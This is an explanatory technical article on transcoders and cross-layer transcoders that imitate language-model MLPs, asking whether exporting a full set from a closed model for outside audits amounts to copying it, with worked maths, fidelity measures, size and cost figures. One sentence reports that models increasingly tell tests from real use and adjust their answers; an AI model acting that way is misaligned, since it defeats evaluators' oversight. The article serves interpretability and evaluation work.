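# Transcoders and Cross-Layer Transcoders as Exportable Replacement Models

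## What is a transcoder, and why does exporting a full set from a closed model raise a question?

A transcoder is a neural network that imitates a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a component in each layer of a large language model. It takes the same input as the MLP and tries to produce the same output, using a very large number of simple units. Only a few units are active at any moment, and people can often tell what an active unit responds to. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, use transcoders to follow a model's computation step by step. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) tested the idea, which others had proposed but not explored, on models of 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a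 more elaborate version on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from their employer, Anthropic.

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a closed model, so Anthropic does not publish its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anthropic's staff can train whatever they like on it. The decision is harder when outside researchers train a transcoder for every layer of a closed model and then ask to take the whole set away. Someone has to decide whether that set is a research tool or a working copy of much of the model, and the answer depends first on what an MLP does.

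### One token through the model

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The cat sat on the", the model turns each of the five tokens into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Every block adds to it twice, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write (leaving out some rescaling steps):

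$$h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h')$$

The first addition comes from the attention layer. For the final "the", this layer computes how strongly to read from each earlier position, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions, such as that a cat is doing the sitting. These weights are the attention pattern, and the model recomputes them for every prompt. The second addition comes from the MLP layer, which handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each (setting negative values to zero, for instance), and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The units in the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

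If vectors had only three numbers, the residual stream might start a block at (1, 0, 2). Attention adds (0, 1, 0), giving (1, 1, 2). The MLP takes (1, 1, 2) as input and adds its output, (0.5, 0, −1), so the block ends at (1.5, 1, 1). After the last block, the model converts the final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, with perhaps 0.6 for "mat".

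According to Barez and colleagues, attention layers mainly move and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. In the classic design, the MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, which gives it two thirds of a block's weights. A faithful imitation of all the MLPs would therefore cover much of the model.

### Neurons, features and two kinds of sparse network

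Studying an MLP's neurons one at a time mostly fails to explain it, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions and so has to spread each concept over many neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to give each concept its own.

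Researchers look for better units by training a second network with far more hidden units than the residual stream has dimensions, and penalizing it for using many of them at once. These hidden units are called features. Each has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input, and a decoder vector, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, the phrase "I like cats" activates a feature for words about cats. Few features are active on any one token, so a person can hope to read the list of active ones.

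A *sparse autoencoder* takes a vector of activations from inside the model and rebuilds it out of features, while a *transcoder* imitates the MLP's computation by predicting its output from its input. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes their internal structure as identical apart from their inputs and outputs. In the toy example, a sparse autoencoder on the MLP's output would receive (0.5, 0, −1) and should return the same vector, while a transcoder would receive (1, 1, 2) and should return (0.5, 0, −1).

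This difference matters for export because a transcoder can replace the MLP, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs the MLP's output to work. Interpretability researchers wanted this property for reasons unrelated to copying. A sparse autoencoder's feature is typically a blend of many neurons, so tracing how one feature affects another through an MLP means accounting for all those neurons and their nonlinearities. A transcoder bypasses them, and its features don't seem much harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 random features of each kind from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's to be interpretable.

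Ameisen and colleagues used a more elaborate version called the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. An ordinary transcoder covers a single layer. In a CLT, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so the features for all layers have to be trained together. Below, "a full set" means either a CLT or one ordinary transcoder per layer.

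### How to measure a match

Five measures recur in the literature. Two of them concern the transcoder itself.

*Reconstruction error* measures how far the predicted MLP outputs are from the true ones. It is usually given as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) defines as the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. Suppose an MLP's output were a single number, with values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four tokens. Always guessing the average, 5, gives squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which total 20. A transcoder that predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7 has a total squared error of 2, so its FVU is 2/20, or 0.1.

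*L0* is the average number of features active on a token. If three tokens have 2, 3 and 7 active features, L0 is 4. Real values are higher. McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with a target L0 between 10 and 150, out of many thousands of features. Allowing more active features generally reduces reconstruction error but makes the result harder to read.

The remaining measures look at what happens to the model's predictions when transcoders replace one or more MLPs. Say the two versions give these probabilities after "The cat sat on the":

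| Next token | Original | With transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| floor | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| sofa | 0.1 | 0.2 |

*Cross-entropy loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a body of text, so lower is better. If the next word was "mat", and the original model gave it a probability of 0.6 while the modified model gave it 0.5, their losses are −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, an added loss of 0.18. To judge whether an added loss is large, Dunefsky and colleagues compare it with the loss added by replacing the MLP's output with its average over the dataset.

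*KL divergence* compares the two columns and ignores which word came next. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the original's probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), which is about 0.04. Identical columns would give zero. If the next word had been "floor", the added loss would be zero, but the KL divergence would still be about 0.04 because the predictions changed.

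*Top-1 agreement* is the share of positions at which both versions rank the same token first. Both rank "mat" first here, so this position counts as a match. Three matches in four positions would be 75% agreement. The measure is simple but crude. If the original gave "mat" 0.41 and "floor" 0.40, and the modified model gave the reverse, the position would count as a miss even though the KL divergence is only about 0.0002. If the probability of "mat" fell from 0.95 in the original to 0.40 in the modified model, the position could still count as a match.

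### The export case

Outside evaluators have reasons to want more access to a model than a chat window provides. For example, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) explains that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and adjust their responses, which makes behavioral tests alone less trustworthy. Developers are reluctant to share the weights because anyone who obtains them can run the model.

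A secure enclave is one way around this. It is a computing environment that encrypts its memory in hardware, so even the company running the machine cannot read it. It also issues a signed fingerprint of its software, so each party can check what will happen to its data. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the guarantee holds as long as the chip's secrets stay secret and the cloud company and chip maker do not collude. In the paper's pilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and another organization's private safety prompts both went into an enclave, and the evaluators received only aggregate metrics.

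Unlike a benchmark run, interpretability work needs access to a model's internal activations, which is also feasible in an enclave. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a demonstration by the think tank Pour Demain in which a tool for capturing activations ran on a model of about 744 billion parameters inside an enclave. Confidential computing slowed the work by roughly a third. Proposals for such facilities include controls on what leaves them. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving evaluators analytical signals but not the raw parameters, and controlling what leaves to limit how much of the model anyone can extract.

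Suppose a team with this kind of access runs the closed model on a large body of text, records every MLP's inputs and outputs, trains transcoders on the recordings, and asks to export the full set. The case is hypothetical, but the team would have ordinary scientific reasons for asking.

The main use of transcoders is tracing circuits, the chains of features that lead to a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". They traced paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their initial letters to the answer. Tools for this work are spreading. For example, *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and exploring the resulting graphs.

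Another reason is reproducibility. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders of the same kind, trained from different random starting points, often share fewer than half of their features. Transcoders have the same architecture, so a second team checking a claim about feature 9,188 probably needs the same set of transcoders the first team used.

The team may also want to build monitors that raise an alarm when, for example, a feature linked to jailbreaks becomes active. This is the weakest of the three reasons for exporting the set, because a monitor has to read the live model's activations, which stay with the developer.

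This is not a problem for an open model. McDougall and colleagues published transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version, but anyone can already download Gemma 3 itself. Recipients of a closed model's transcoders would get something they could not otherwise have.

They would also get something different in kind from the usual research output. A circuit chart records a past computation. A single feature is a pair of vectors, one for detecting a pattern and one for its effect. A full set is a program that takes any residual-stream vector at any layer, including one that never arose in the enclave, and predicts what the MLP would have added. The set is also too large to be a summary. At 32 features per residual-stream dimension, a ratio that Barez and colleagues use to estimate the size of CLTs, even a one-layer transcoder has eight times as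 many weights as a classic MLP.

### Two first impressions, and three meanings of "approximation"

A full set of transcoders can be seen as only an analysis tool, since it contains none of the original MLP matrices and no attention layers, was built to be read, and can accumulate errors from one layer to the next. It can also be seen as a copy of the MLPs, since it is trained to reproduce their outputs, and Ameisen and colleagues call the model that results from substituting it for the MLPs a "replacement model". Existing security categories do not settle how to classify it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list "Model Theft" and "Capability Reconstruction" as separate risks of outside access. A set of transcoders seems to fit the first badly, and to fit the second only if it retains enough of the model's ability.

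Both reactions accept that transcoders are a "functional approximation" of the MLPs, a phrase that can mean at least three things.

It can mean *similar outputs on ordinary text*. The fidelity measures above test this when researchers compute them on text like the training data. This is a limited claim. The functions x and |x| agree on every positive number, so somebody who tried only positive numbers would think they were the same function.

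It can mean *the same function on all inputs*, including rare languages, strange prompts and deliberate attacks. For example, x and |x| agree on all non-negative numbers but differ at −1, so they are not the same function. No finite set of tests can prove this stronger claim, though one clear failure can refute it.

It can also mean *the same internal workings*. The expressions (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 give the same answer for every x but reach it by different steps. Ameisen and colleagues can correct their replacement model so that its outputs match the original's exactly on a single prompt, but they warn that the two may still use different mechanisms. To check, they disturb both models in the same way and compare how each responds.

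In an export request, the developer and the researchers need different things from this list. A developer afraid of losing a product should care about outputs, because a copy that reaches the right answers by other steps would still compete with the original. Researchers who want to explain the original need the workings to match, and can tolerate some error in the outputs. A set of transcoders might do well by one standard and badly by the other, so a high fidelity score does not by itself justify the researchers' request, and they might still learn something from a set with a low score.

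## How do transcoders take the place of a model's MLPs?

When a transcoder replaces an MLP, the rest of the model runs as before. The transcoder computes its output from its input differently than the MLP does. Researchers have built several versions of transcoders.

### One transcoder per layer

Dunefsky and colleagues define a transcoder with two equations:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

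Here $x$ is the vector that enters the MLP at one token position. Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is one feature's encoder vector. Multiplying the matrix by $x$ gives each feature a score, adding the constant vector $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts the scores, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The result, $z$, is the list of feature activations. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one feature's decoder vector. The second equation multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's activation, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The sum, $\hat{y}$, is the prediction of the MLP's true output $y$.

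The toy MLP from earlier turned (1, 1, 2) into (0.5, 0, −1). A transcoder for it might have three features and no constants:

| Feature | Encoder vector | Score on (1, 1, 2) | Decoder vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | (0.2, 0, −0.4) | (0.4, 0, −0.8) |
| B | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | (0.2, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) |
| C | (0, 1, −1) | −1 | (0, 0.5, 0) | none |

The prediction is (0.5, 0, −0.8), which misses the last entry by 0.2, for a squared error of 0.04.

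Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to make a loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared error. $S(z)$ is a penalty that grows with feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Suppose each active feature adds 0.02 to the loss. With A and B both active, the squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.04, for a total of 0.08. Without B, the squared error rises to 0.05 but the penalty falls to 0.02, for a total of 0.07. Training would therefore drop B, even though the prediction gets slightly worse.

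Dunefsky and colleagues use the sum of the activations as the penalty (an L1 penalty). It is easy to optimize, but it makes a strong activation cost more than a weak one, so training pushes activations below the values that would fit best. McDougall and colleagues penalize the number of active features instead, and replace ReLU with a function called JumpReLU:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

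Here $u$ is a feature's score and $\theta$ is a positive threshold learned for that feature during training. A threshold of 1 would leave feature A at its full value of 2 and switch B off. A count changes in whole steps, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow and uses an approximate one instead.

TopK controls sparsity more directly, by keeping the $k$ highest scores and setting the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. *Cross-Layer TopK*, a paper from ByteDance and two universities, compares the two methods on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, with a target of 360 active features per token. JumpReLU ended at 452, and 41% of its features were dead, meaning that they had not activated in the last 8.2 million tokens of training. With TopK, about 3% were dead. Dead features take up space in an export and contribute almost nothing, so the nominal size of a set can overstate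 how many useful features it contains.

A skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\,x$$

$W_{\mathrm{skip}}$ is a square matrix with the same dimension as the residual stream. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, such as rotating or rescaling a vector, and the matrix can handle that part without using any features. McDougall and colleagues found that adding it lowers reconstruction error at a given L0. The skip path is dense, so all of it acts on every token, but L0 does not count it. Two sets of transcoders with the same L0 can therefore differ in how much of their output comes from readable features.

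### Features that write to many layers

McDougall and colleagues credit the cross-layer transcoder to a 2024 Anthropic report by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on sparse coding across layers. Ameisen and colleagues then built their circuit-tracing method on it. For a model with $L$ layers, they write:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

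Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$, and $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of that layer's features. The matrix $W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ contains the decoder vectors that features at layer $\ell'$ use to write to the MLP output at layer $\ell$. For example, the predicted output for layer 3 is the sum of the contributions from features at layers 1, 2 and 3.

Cross-layer transcoders are designed to avoid duplicate features. When a concept stays relevant through ten layers, ordinary transcoders tend to learn a separate feature for it in each one, which fills circuit graphs with repeated entries. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use one feature with a different decoder vector for each layer.

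The loss adds up errors and penalties over all the layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i} \rVert\, a^{\ell}_i\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $a^{\ell}_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec},i}$ is that feature's decoder vectors concatenated. The tanh function is zero for an inactive feature and levels off at one for a strongly active feature, so the penalty works like a smooth count of active features. The constant $c$ sets how quickly the function levels off. Multiplying by the length of the decoder vectors prevents training from lowering the penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder vectors to match.

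TopK works for CLTs too. *Cross-Layer TopK* ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the top 360 for each token, instead of keeping ten in each of the 36 layers. After training, most of the middle layers had 12 to 14 active features each, while the last layer averaged 0.9, because features from earlier layers supplied most of its output.

This sharing makes it hard to release only part of a CLT. A developer could release the ordinary transcoder for layer 20 while withholding the others, but a CLT's prediction for layer 20 requires the encoders of layers 1 to 20 and their decoders into layer 20.

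### Running the full replacement model

Putting the transcoders where the MLPs were gives the full replacement model. It processes a prompt as follows:

1. The original embedding matrix turns each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream at that position.
2. The original attention layer computes its attention pattern from the current vectors and adds its output to them.
3. The model rescales each vector, as it would before an MLP, and the encoder computes the feature activations.
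4. The decoders turn the activations into a predicted MLP output. For a CLT, this step also uses activations stored from earlier layers.
5. The model adds the prediction to the residual stream and repeats steps 2 to 4 for the next layer.
6. After the last layer, the original output matrix turns the final vector into scores for the next token.

The full replacement model never runs the original MLPs. It uses the original model's attention layers, embedding and output matrices, and rescaling steps, which a set of transcoders does not include. With those parts, it can generate text from any prompt, one token at a time.

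Suppose that, in the toy example, training has dropped feature B, so the transcoder outputs (0.4, 0, −0.8). The original block ended at (1.5, 1, 1), but the replacement ends at (1.4, 1, 1.2). The next layer's attention and encoder then receive a vector that the original model would not have produced. Ameisen and colleagues train their CLTs only on vectors from the original model, so in the replacement model the CLTs receive inputs unlike their training data, and their errors can compound from layer to layer.

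### The local replacement model, and why it stays behind

Ameisen and colleagues remove these errors to study one prompt closely. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its rescaling factors and the true output of every MLP. They compute each transcoder's prediction from the original model's residual stream and subtract it from the true output. In the toy example, the difference is (0.5, 0, −1) − (0.4, 0, −0.8) = (0.1, 0, −0.2). The local replacement model adds this difference back as a constant correction, so the block ends at exactly (1.5, 1, 1). With a correction for every layer and token position, and the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed at their recorded values, the local replacement model's output matches the original model's exactly.

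Fixing those values also leaves the features' own thresholds as the only nonlinear steps, so each feature's score is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the input tokens and the corrections. Researchers can read off the size of each contribution and show it in a circuit chart.

An exact match is therefore no evidence that the transcoders are good. A transcoder that always returned zero would also match exactly, because the corrections would then contain the entire MLP output. A better measure is how much of the computation runs through features rather than through corrections, which have no readable explanation.

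The corrections also tie the local model to its prompt. Suppose a team builds a local model for "The cat sat on the", and it gives "mat" a probability of 0.6, as the original does. To predict the word after "mat", the local model needs attention patterns and corrections for a sixth position, which the team can get only by running the original on the longer text. Changing "cat" to "dog" also makes the corrections out of date from the second position onward. Because the local model depends on the original for every new token, it can't replace the original as a working model. A team could still export it as a record of one prompt and test changes to features within that record.

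Public software also depends on the original model. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library whose central object is called "ReplacementModel". To create one, the user names a set of transcoders and the original model, and the library loads both. Error-corrected circuit tracing on new prompts would therefore still have to happen inside the enclave, even if the researchers had exported the transcoders. Outside it, they could read the features, inspect the fixed connections between them, and recheck charts they had already made.

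### How large a set is

One example is Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta with 16 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and 8,192 neurons per MLP (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*). Its MLPs are *gated*, like those of most recent models. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other, so each MLP needs three weight matrices instead of the classic two.

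A public CLT for this model has 32,768 features per layer. Each of its matrices has 32,768 × 2,048 entries, or about 67 million. Every layer has one encoder matrix. Layer 1 has 16 decoder matrices, one for each layer it writes to, layer 2 has 15, and so on down to one for layer 16. That makes 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 decoder matrices in total.

| Component | Matrices | Parameters in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
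| Original MLPs | 48 | 16.8 million | 0.8 billion |
| CLT encoders | 16 | 67.1 million | 1.1 billion |
| CLT decoders | 136 | 67.1 million | 9.1 billion |
| Ordinary transcoders with as many features | 32 | 67.1 million | 2.1 billion |

The CLT has about 10.2 billion parameters, nearly 13 times as many as the MLPs it imitates. Ordinary transcoders with the same number of features would have less than three times as many parameters as the MLPs. The gap widens with depth because the number of decoder matrices in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers. By the same arithmetic, the CLT from *Cross-Layer TopK* has about 94 billion parameters, while the MLPs of Qwen3-8B have 5.4 billion.

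### Why a larger imitation can be less accurate

If size were the only constraint, a set this large could easily hold an exact copy of the MLPs. But the open CLT for Qwen3-8B leaves about 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, mainly because a transcoder can use only a tiny fraction of its features on any one token.

In Llama 3.2 1B, nearly all of an MLP's 8,192 neurons contribute to its output. In the public CLT, Shabalin and Piotrowski counted about seven active features per token at the layer two thirds of the way through the model. If all 16 layers had seven, the prediction for the last layer would be a combination of at most 112 fixed vectors in a space of 2,048 dimensions. The other half a million features would contribute nothing on that token, but the CLT includes them because different tokens need different features.

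Adding features makes it more likely that some decoder vector points in nearly the right direction, but it reduces the reconstruction error only modestly. *Cross-Layer TopK* found that doubling the number of features lowered the error by about 11%, so an error of 27% would fall to roughly 24%.

Restricting the original MLPs in the same way also damages them. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and left their weights unchanged, the reconstruction error rose above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. A rescaling step that Gemma 3 applies after each MLP probably made the result look worse than it would for other models, and a little further training repaired much of the damage to the model's predictions. Even so, limiting the number of active units can cause large errors without any fault in the weights.

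The form of a transcoder's features also makes gated MLPs harder to imitate. A gated neuron multiplies two linear projections of its input, while a transcoder feature computes one projection and compares it with a threshold. Approximating that product can take several features, each of which counts toward L0.

Because of sparsity, a large set of features also takes less compute to run than its size suggests. For each token, the Llama CLT computes all 32,768 scores in a layer, which takes about 67 million multiplications, compared with about 50 million for the original MLP. Decoding adds little if the software skips inactive features, as *CLT-Forge* does, so the replacement needs only about a third more arithmetic than the MLPs. However, all 10 billion parameters still have to be stored. Hanna and colleagues keep the decoders on disk by default and load them when needed, because transcoders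 are often much larger than the model.

### What training costs

Training a transcoder the standard way requires only recordings of each MLP's inputs and outputs, not the MLP's weights. *CLT-Forge* reports that the recordings for 300 million tokens of Llama 3.2 1B took up about 20 terabytes, or 4 after compression. Teams shuffle the tokens so that each training batch mixes many texts, then train the transcoder as they would any other network. Ameisen and colleagues found that skipping the shuffle made the results much worse.

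McDougall and colleagues refine some of their transcoders in a short second stage. They put the transcoder's output into the running model and also penalize the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's. This stage requires the original model because gradients must pass back through its later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues give cost estimates for CLTs on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, in hours on Nvidia's H100 chip at 50% efficiency:

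| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | about 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | about 3,844 |

On a server with eight such chips, the smaller run would take about 26 hours and the larger one about 20 days. These estimates follow from the size of the CLT, which for Gemma 2 2B would have roughly 65 billion parameters, given the model's 26 layers and 2,304-dimensional residual stream. The usual rule of thumb of six training operations per parameter per token gives 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations, close to the published figure.

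Actual runs fall both above and below these estimates. *CLT-Forge* trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100s, using 300 million tokens. Anthropic's largest run for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and used about 16 billion tokens, six times the features and five times the tokens of the 9B estimate. None of these figures includes failed attempts. JumpReLU in particular tends to need several attempts because nobody can predict from the penalty how many features will be active.

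An outside team with a modest computing budget could therefore train a CLT on a small closed model, but would more likely use ordinary transcoders for a large one. Public releases follow the same pattern.

### Which sets are public

The largest collection is Gemma Scope 2, which has transcoders with and without skip paths for the five Gemma 3 models. It has CLTs for only the 270M and 1B models, even though McDougall and colleagues reduced the training compute by initializing each CLT from trained single-layer transcoders. The 27B model has 62 layers, so a CLT for it would need 1,953 decoder matrices. With 32,768 features per layer, the CLT would have about 355 billion parameters, compared with 22 billion for ordinary transcoders of the same width.

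Even ordinary transcoder sets vary widely in size, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much of a model a set contains. The 27B model's MLPs have about 21.5 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2's narrower complete set has 16,384 features per layer and about 11 billion parameters, excluding skip paths. The wider one has 262,144 features per layer and about 175 billion parameters, also excluding skip paths.

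Other groups have also produced transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode to replicate and extend the circuit-tracing work on other models. The company BluelightAI publishes CLTs for models in the Qwen3 family. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, supports a transcoder set for Qwen3-1.7B to which the research group OpenMOSS added sparse replacements for the attention layers.

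| Original model | Ordinary transcoders | CLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All five sizes | 270M and 1B |
| Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Two sets from Hanna and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Yes | 32,768 features per layer |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two widths from OpenMOSS | None in these collections |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B, from Hanna and colleagues | 0.6B from BluelightAI, 8B from *Cross-Layer TopK* |

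All of these models are open, so the releases give outsiders plenty of material for measuring how well the transcoders imitate the MLPs, but they set no precedent for exporting transcoders from a closed model.

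## How closely do transcoders match MLP outputs when fed the original's activations?

The easiest way to test a set of transcoders is to run the original model and give each transcoder the vector that enters the MLP at its layer. One transcoder's errors then don't affect the inputs to the others. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls this the clean-input protocol. The error-propagating protocol instead runs the full replacement model, where errors can build up from layer to layer. All the reconstruction errors below come from clean inputs, so they show the transcoders at their best.

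### Anthropic's two figures

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on two models. These are the results for the largest CLT on each:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token (L0) | 88 | 235 |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training text | Pretraining text only | Pretraining and fine-tuning text |
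| Sparsity penalty as the CLTs grew | Kept constant | Raised |
| Normalized error, averaged over layers | about 11.5% | 21.7% |

The Haiku CLT had three times as many features as the smaller CLT and used nearly three times as many on each token, yet its error in reconstructing MLP outputs was almost twice as large. More capable models may be harder to imitate, but these two runs can't establish that, because they share little more than the architecture and the form of the loss. The training text, the amount of training and the sparsity all differed.

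Comparisons between CLT sizes on a single model are cleaner, but still imperfect. On the 18-layer model, the error fell as the CLTs grew, while L0 stayed roughly fixed. On Haiku, L0 would have risen with size under a constant penalty, so the team raised the penalty, and both L0 and the error fell. The larger CLTs also trained for more steps on both models, so the improvement reflects extra training as well as extra features.

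An error of 11.5% is also larger than it sounds, because variance is a squared quantity. If the figure is an FVU and an MLP's output typically lies 10 units from its average, the prediction typically misses by about 3.4 units. At 21.7%, it misses by about 4.7 units.

However, a reconstruction error of 21.7% doesn't measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Shabalin and Piotrowski cut MLPs down to their most active neurons, then added extra terms that lowered the reconstruction error but didn't change the KL divergence of the model's predictions. Some of the variance in an MLP's output apparently has little effect on what the model predicts.

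### The middle layers are the hardest

An average over layers also hides large differences between them. *Cross-Layer TopK* trained CLTs on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. With 10 active features in every layer, the average error was 27.64%, but it was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers, more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last layer.

A set of transcoders with a respectable average fit can still imitate the model's middle layers poorly. This matters for judging a copy because every token passes through every layer.

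Sharing the sparsity budget across all layers lowered the average error only slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%. The error fell in 27 layers, including drops of 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points in layers 15 to 19, but it rose in the last nine, by 2.2 points in one of them. The middle layers still had errors of around 40%.

### What lowers the error, and what it costs

The same paper measures two other ways to lower the error, changing one thing at a time. Across CLTs with 8,192 to 32,768 features per layer, the error fell in proportion to the number of features raised to the power −0.16. Across budgets of 5 to 20 active features per layer, it fell in proportion to the budget raised to the power −0.13. For Qwen3-8B, these curves imply roughly the following:

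| Change | Effect on error | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 to 32,768 features per layer | 30% to 27% | 47 billion more parameters |
| 10 to 20 active features per layer | 27% to 25% | 720 features to read per token instead of 360 |
| Pooled instead of equal budgets | 27.6% to 27.1% | Higher error in the last nine layers |

Both curves flatten quickly. Halving the error only by widening the CLT would take about 76 times as many features, or roughly 7 trillion parameters. Halving it only by letting more features be active would take about 2,000 active features per layer, a sixth of the number of neurons in the original MLP and far too many to read. These extrapolations go well beyond the tested range, so they indicate only the scale of the problem. Longer training probably wouldn't solve it either, since the loss had leveled off by the end of the 3.2 billion training tokens.

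Increasing the number of active features (L0) may reduce readability less than the table suggests. McDougall and colleagues found that raising L0 had no significant effect on automated interpretability scores for sparse autoencoders on Gemma 3 1B, though circuits with more features are harder to follow. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because that gave them readable circuit charts. Gemma Scope 2 includes ordinary transcoders for every layer with a target L0 of either 10 or 100, so users can choose.

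McDougall and colleagues' skip connections lowered the error at a given L0 for both CLTs and ordinary transcoders. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose had already reported this benefit for ordinary transcoders in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), with no loss in interpretability scores. In Gemma 3 27B, the skip connection is an extra matrix of about 29 million parameters per layer, which adds 16% to the parameter count of transcoders with 16,384 features and 1% to that of transcoders with 262,144. The main drawback is reduced readability, and Paulo and colleagues left interpreting the matrix to future work.

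Letting features write to several layers also helps. Ameisen and colleagues' CLTs had lower error than their ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features. With equal training compute, though, the CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others.

The error also depends on the rule that determines which features are active, so someone who has the weights but not the rule can get much larger errors. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested a public set of skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B whose release does not state the rule. The same weights gave an error of 15% with TopK and 99% with plain ReLU, which is hardly better than always guessing the average.

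*Cross-Layer TopK* reports a smaller mismatch of this kind. The researchers trained one CLT with a limit on the total number of active features across a batch of tokens. No such batch exists when the CLT runs on a single text, so they gave each feature a fixed threshold for that case. They set these thresholds too high, especially for rare features, and the error rose from 26.98% in training to 29.04% in use. An export reviewer should therefore ask for the error of the version that would leave the enclave.

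### What the features leave out

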